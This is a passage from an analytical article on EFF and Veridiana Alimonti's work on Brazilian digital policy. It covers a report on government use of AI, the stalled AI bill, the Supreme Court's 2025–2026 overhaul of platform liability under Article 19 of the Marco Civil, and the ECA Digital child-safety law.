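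But speed can also protect rights. A family that waits months for emergency money is also worse off, and Tavares accepted that automation can speed up benefits and reduce fraud. Her example is a stronger argument for letting people appeal to a human than for avoiding automation. This view is consistent with the report, which rules out systems whose *sole* purpose is to save money. A cheaper system could pass if the government could show that it also served people better.

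The report does not address data management or who owns the technology that governments rely on. These omissions matter for a plan like Brazil's, which depends on connecting databases. Each system might pass the test even as the government became dependent on a company for the servers behind all of them. The report also does not specifically address the rights to work and education, environmental issues, or guarantees for migrants.

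### Uptake

By the end of 2024, EFF had used the report in training for public prosecutors in Mexico and had strengthened its ties with the Public Defender's Office in the state of São Paulo, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. EFF does not say which of its staff did this work. According to EFF's page for the report, Alimonti and Priscilla Ruiz Guillén of ARTICLE 19's office for Mexico and Central America co-wrote an article for the Mexican news site Animal Político about the principles.

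Five experts from Latin American organisations wrote about how the report could help them. Juan Diego Castañeda of Colombia's Fundación Karisma applied its standards to Sisbén, and objected that people have no procedure for getting a hearing on their classification and do not know how the state decides it. Tomás Pomar of the Argentine group ODIA compared the report with his group's lawsuit over facial recognition in Buenos Aires. A court had ordered the city to disconnect the system, partly because it lacked transparency, but the manufacturer still refused to show its datasets. The order came before the report, so it is evidence that such arguments can succeed in court, but not of the report's influence.

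All five were favourable, but four of them had also advised on the report. Interest from prosecutors and public defenders is probably a better sign, because they can challenge a government's use of AI. When EFF reviewed the year, two months after publication, it named no government that had adopted the framework, and it is unclear whether any has since.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil may soon have a general law on AI. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco proposed it in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023) to protect fundamental rights and ensure that AI systems are safe and reliable. The Senate approved a version in December 2024. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

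In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote on the AI bill. The deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still working on his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first. By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Caldero (2026) reported in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November.

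Alimonti does not appear to have taken a position on the bill under her own name. Her 2024 report is about Brazil's existing treaty obligations, which apply whether or not Congress passes the bill.

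## Platform liability and children's safety online, 2024 to 2026

### Two old lawsuits

On 27 November 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court took up the challenge to Article 19 of the Marco Civil. The article, which Alimonti had defended since 2013, made a service liable for a user's post only if the service disobeyed a court order to remove it. In December she explained the dispute in the first of three EFF articles about it. *Informe de jurisprudencia 2*, a case-law review by CELE, an Argentine research centre on free expression, cites that piece under her name.

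The challenge came from two lawsuits more than a decade old. In one, students had created a community on Orkut, Google's social network, to insult their high school teacher. She asked Google to delete it, but the company did so only after a court ruled against it, and the two sides went on arguing about compensation. In the other, someone had impersonated a woman with an offensive fake account, and Facebook left it up after she complained. The first judge refused her compensation because of Article 19. But an appeals court held that the article conflicted with the constitution's protection of consumers. That reasoning was awkward for Alimonti, who had presented the article as a protection for consumers in her 2019 interview with Idec.

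In cases like these, the Supreme Court also approves a "thesis", a set of rules to guide lower courts. It therefore had to decide whether Article 19 was constitutional, and whether services must monitor what people post and remove offensive material without a court order.

Justice Dias Toffoli voted first. He wanted to strike down Article 19 and make notice and takedown the general rule. Until then, it had been the rule for private sexual images. A service would be liable for some posts even if nobody had complained. His list included terrorism, racism and violence against women, but also notoriously false claims that could disrupt an election.

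### The argument about incentives

Alimonti had long argued that a company facing liability will delete lawful posts to be safe. Toffoli's vote would exempt a service from liability for a post it had not been notified about if there was reasonable doubt about whether the post was illegal. She answered that companies would not rely on this exemption, since a judge might later decide that the doubt was not reasonable.

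Suppose, for illustration, that a company is 90 per cent sure a judge would accept its doubts, and that losing would cost it 10,000 reais. If the case goes to court, leaving the post up has an expected cost of 1,000 reais. Even if only one person in a hundred would sue, the expected cost is 10 reais, which is probably more than the company earns from the post. So the company deletes the post, even though it would almost certainly have been allowed to keep it.

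A company that is liable for illegal posts even without a complaint has to look for them itself, which at scale means using automated filters. These filters can confuse videos that document violence with videos that celebrate it. Alimonti gave examples of filters removing the wrong things. During protests in Chile, platforms classified posts about police repression as violent and restricted them. In 2021, Instagram censored images of a police operation in Jacarezinho, then the deadliest in Rio de Janeiro's history.

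She also cited figures on Brazilian court rulings. InternetLab found that appeals courts refused more than 60 per cent of requests to remove content. Data from Abraji, an association of investigative journalists, indicated that judges granted about half of such requests at some stage and later reversed some of those decisions. A platform that granted every request would therefore delete a lot of lawful material. But people who go to court are probably a small and unusual share of those who complain, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary complaints.

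Her other main worry was competition. Facebook and YouTube already have expensive moderation software that small services lack, so a general duty to monitor would strengthen the companies that the Court wanted to restrain. The argument is persuasive about monitoring but less so about notice and takedown, since a small forum can at least read its complaints, though it would have difficulty paying a lawyer to judge them.

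### Why opinion turned, and what EFF wanted instead

By the time EFF published its other two articles in June 2025, most of the justices had voted against the old rule. EFF's *Major Setback for Intermediary Liability in Brazil* (2025) traces the change in opinion to events after 2014. Attitudes to platforms hardened after Jair Bolsonaro's election as president in 2018, amid concern about disinformation and political violence. After he lost the 2022 election, the far right's campaign to overturn the result, which made use of social media, culminated in January 2023. Investigators later uncovered related plans to kill the new president, the vice-president and Justice Alexandre de Moraes, one of the judges in this case.

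Online content also encouraged a wave of threats and attacks in schools in early 2023, and young people were injured and killed attempting social media "challenges". In 2025 Meta changed its policies, and the US government restricted visas for foreign officials it accused of limiting free speech. Many Brazilians saw the visa policy as an attack on their Supreme Court.

Congress had been debating a broader platform law, the "Fake News bill", but the bill stalled and attention moved to the two pending lawsuits. Because the lawsuits were about liability and monitoring, the Court spent little time on alternatives such as transparency rules and risk assessments. EFF thought Article 19 had become a scapegoat.

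This explains well why the debate narrowed, but the article had flaws. As Coutinho (2026) pointed out in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, the old rule did not legally oblige platforms to remove most illegal posts after a complaint. Someone who reported a threat against a school had to hope the company would act voluntarily or a judge would act quickly.

In the third article, EFF (2025) argued that the Court should have kept Article 19. It said large platforms get their power from controlling what people see, and that making them police users would increase that power. It wanted governments to end advertising based on tracking people's behaviour, stop the largest companies from acting as gatekeepers, and spread control over the flow of information. It also wanted rules about how platforms operate, and gave the European Union's Digital Services Act as an example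 because that law left the existing liability rules largely intact.

These remedies target a gap in the Court's debate, which mostly ignored surveillance. But they would do little for a person who needs one illegal post removed today. Most would also require legislation, and Congress had just failed to pass a bill.

### The ruling and its revision

On 26 June 2025 the Court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional by eight votes to three. André Mendonça and Nunes Marques were among the dissenters, according to Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court Changes Platform Liability Regime*. The majority found that the article gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court Modifies the Internet Civil Framework and Expands Platform Liability* adds that the majority thought the article was no longer enough to prevent disinformation and crime online.

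The justices had disagreed about what should replace the old rule. Cristiano Zanin would have kept it for "neutral" services that do not recommend or promote posts. Luís Roberto Barroso would have kept it for all civil wrongs. Moraes wanted to treat social networks like traditional media. EFF objected that a newspaper creates or buys each article, while a platform carries a huge volume of other people's posts. According to the STF's own summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, the justices eventually reached consensus on the thesis.

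The Court published its full opinion in November 2025. Companies, platforms and civil society groups had asked it to clarify the thesis, and it heard their requests in June 2026. Toffoli spoke for more than five hours on the first day (Coutinho, 2026, *No STF, Toffoli aponta ajustes em decisão sobre Marco Civil da Internet*). On 17 June the justices unanimously approved a revised text and declared the decision final, so nobody can challenge it further (Richter, 2026, *STF confirma regras para responsabilizar big techs por conteúdo ilegal*).

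The new rules apply from 5 August 2025. They also cover earlier posts that were still online after that date, but do not reopen cases in which courts have issued a final ruling. Companies had 60 days from 18 June 2026 to implement the duties on serious crimes.

### Five posts under the old and new rules

*Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), a bulletin from the federal appeals court TRF6, reproduces the revised thesis. The extent of the change depends on the kind of post.

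Article 19 still applies to defamatory posts, so a service is liable only if it disobeys a court order. Suppose a customer writes that a restaurant owner cheats his staff, and the owner calls this a lie. The service may remove the post after a complaint, but does not have to. The Court added that once a judge has found a post unlawful, every social network must remove identical posts after a notice, without a new order.

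Under the old rule, a service that received a complaint about an unlawful post, such as one publishing a stranger's medical records, could wait for a court order before removing it. Now the service is liable if it leaves the post up after a complaint, unless it examined the post carefully and can show reasonable doubt that it was unlawful. The service and the author are jointly liable, so the victim can claim the full compensation from either. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF Clarifies Liability Framework for Application Providers* advises services to document why they leave a post up.

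The same rule covers accounts that people report as fake. Applied to the two original lawsuits, the new regime would therefore probably make Facebook liable for ignoring the complaint about the fake account, but still let Google wait for a court order before deleting the community that insulted the teacher.

Article 19 made no exception for advertisements, so a platform that ran an advertisement for a fraudulent investment could wait for a court order before removing it. The law now presumes that the platform is at fault, even if nobody complained. The platform can escape liability by proving that it acted diligently and took the advertisement down within a reasonable time. The same presumption applies when someone spreads unlawful posts by artificial means, such as a network of automated accounts.

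The Court made a closed list of serious crimes for which a service must remove content immediately: certain attacks on democracy, terrorism, encouraging suicide or self-harm, inciting discrimination, crimes against women because of their sex, serious crimes against children, and human trafficking. Previously, a service could usually wait for a court order, although a notice was enough to require removal of child sexual abuse material.

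But a service is liable under this duty only for a "systemic failure", meaning it did not take adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. Measures are adequate if they provide the highest level of safety the technology allows for that type of service. If a platform has a good system for finding recruitment posts by traffickers but misses one, it is not liable for that post unless it also fails to act after a complaint.

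A user whose post is removed can ask a court to restore it, and the user or the service can ask for an interim order to prevent removal. But the service owes no compensation even if the user wins. This supports Alimonti's argument about incentives, because a service can lose money by leaving such a post up but not by wrongly deleting it.

The old rule still applies to private messages on messaging apps, personal e-mail and services mainly for closed video or voice meetings. This exception covers only interpersonal communication, so a large public channel on a messaging app may fall outside it.

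### The safeguards

EFF lost on its main request, to keep Article 19, but it had also asked for minimum safeguards in case the Court abandoned that rule. The June 2025 thesis included two of them, the "systemic failure" test and the separate treatment of private messages. Platforms must also adopt rules that provide for notices, due process and annual transparency reports. EFF also welcomed the decision to keep requiring court orders for defamation.

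The Court added the protection for reasonable doubt a year later. In the numerical example above, the protection helps only if companies trust judges to accept their assessments. A company that keeps good records might become more confident of this over time.

The Court did not adopt detailed requirements for complaints. Article 21 already requires a notice to identify the exact post, but EFF had also wanted complainants to explain why they thought it illegal. The justices also did not generally distinguish between large and small services. The 2026 revision keeps Article 19 for services that do not interfere with the flow of communication, which might protect a small forum that only lists posts by date. Baker McKenzie calls this a novel concept, and courts will have to decide what it covers.

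Barroso, Zanin and Flávio Dino had already voted for the systemic approach when EFF recommended it in its third article, so the list of safeguards is not a measure of EFF's influence.

The Court's thesis also sets no deadlines for removing posts or answering complaints. Two federal decrees of 2026, Nos. 12,975 and 12,976, deal with the same subject. The Court confirmed that the executive may regulate it within constitutional limits, and repeated its request for Congress to pass a law replacing the Court's interim rules.

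### How others saw the ruling

Some lawyers thought the old rule had protected companies far too much. Almeida (2025), in *Big Tech, the Supreme Court and Brazil’s New Era of Civil Liability*, wrote that it gave them near-total immunity. This is a fair description of their position before a court order, when they could ignore most complaints without legal risk, but a company that disobeyed an order could be held liable. Görgen (2025), in *Brazil Has a Bridge to Defending the Internet*, called the ruling a landmark. He advises the federal government and is a member of CGI.br, where Alimonti once represented civil society.

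Others worried more about what would replace the rule. *Brazil's Supreme Court Overturns Platform Liability Rules*, in Tech Policy Press, warned that platforms might remove posts preemptively for fear of lawsuits, or that politicians might use the new regime to suppress information, but also that platforms might remain immune.

The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to leave a harmful post up or take a lawful one down. Victims had to go to court under the old rule while the post stayed up, but now people whose lawful posts are removed may have to go to court to get them back. Alimonti's case is strongest for criticism of powerful people, since they have the most to gain from removing it, and the Court largely kept the rule she defended for such criticism. Her argument still matters for posts about race, religion or attacks on democracy, where political speech can be close to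 a crime and a cautious company has good reason to delete it.

Nobody has yet shown whether platforms in Brazil now remove more lawful posts. The annual transparency reports should help, but a count of complaints will not be enough. Someone would also have to examine a sample of the deleted posts and estimate how many a court would have allowed.

### The ECA Digital

While the Court was revising its rules, a separate law on children's safety, the ECA Digital, took effect in March 2026 (Dias, *Brazil Wants to Reshape The Internet for Kids*, 2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had signed it on 17 September 2025. Human Rights Watch, which supported the law, wrote in *Brazil Passes Landmark Law to Protect Children Online* (2025) that it requires services children are likely to use to give them the highest levels of privacy and safety by default. *Brazil's Digital ECA* (Future of Privacy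 Forum, 2025) explains that services also need age checks and tools for parents, and that penalties range from a warning to permanent suspension in Brazil. The government left the technical requirements for age checks to the data protection authority, ANPD, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil Regulates the Children and Adolescents Online Safety Act*.

In April 2026, EFF submitted comments on regulations to implement the law, titled *Comentários da Electronic Frontier Foundation à regulamentação da Lei 15.211/2025*. According to Jornal da Unicamp, EFF generally argues that mandatory age checks favour large companies because only they can afford the systems and the possible fines.
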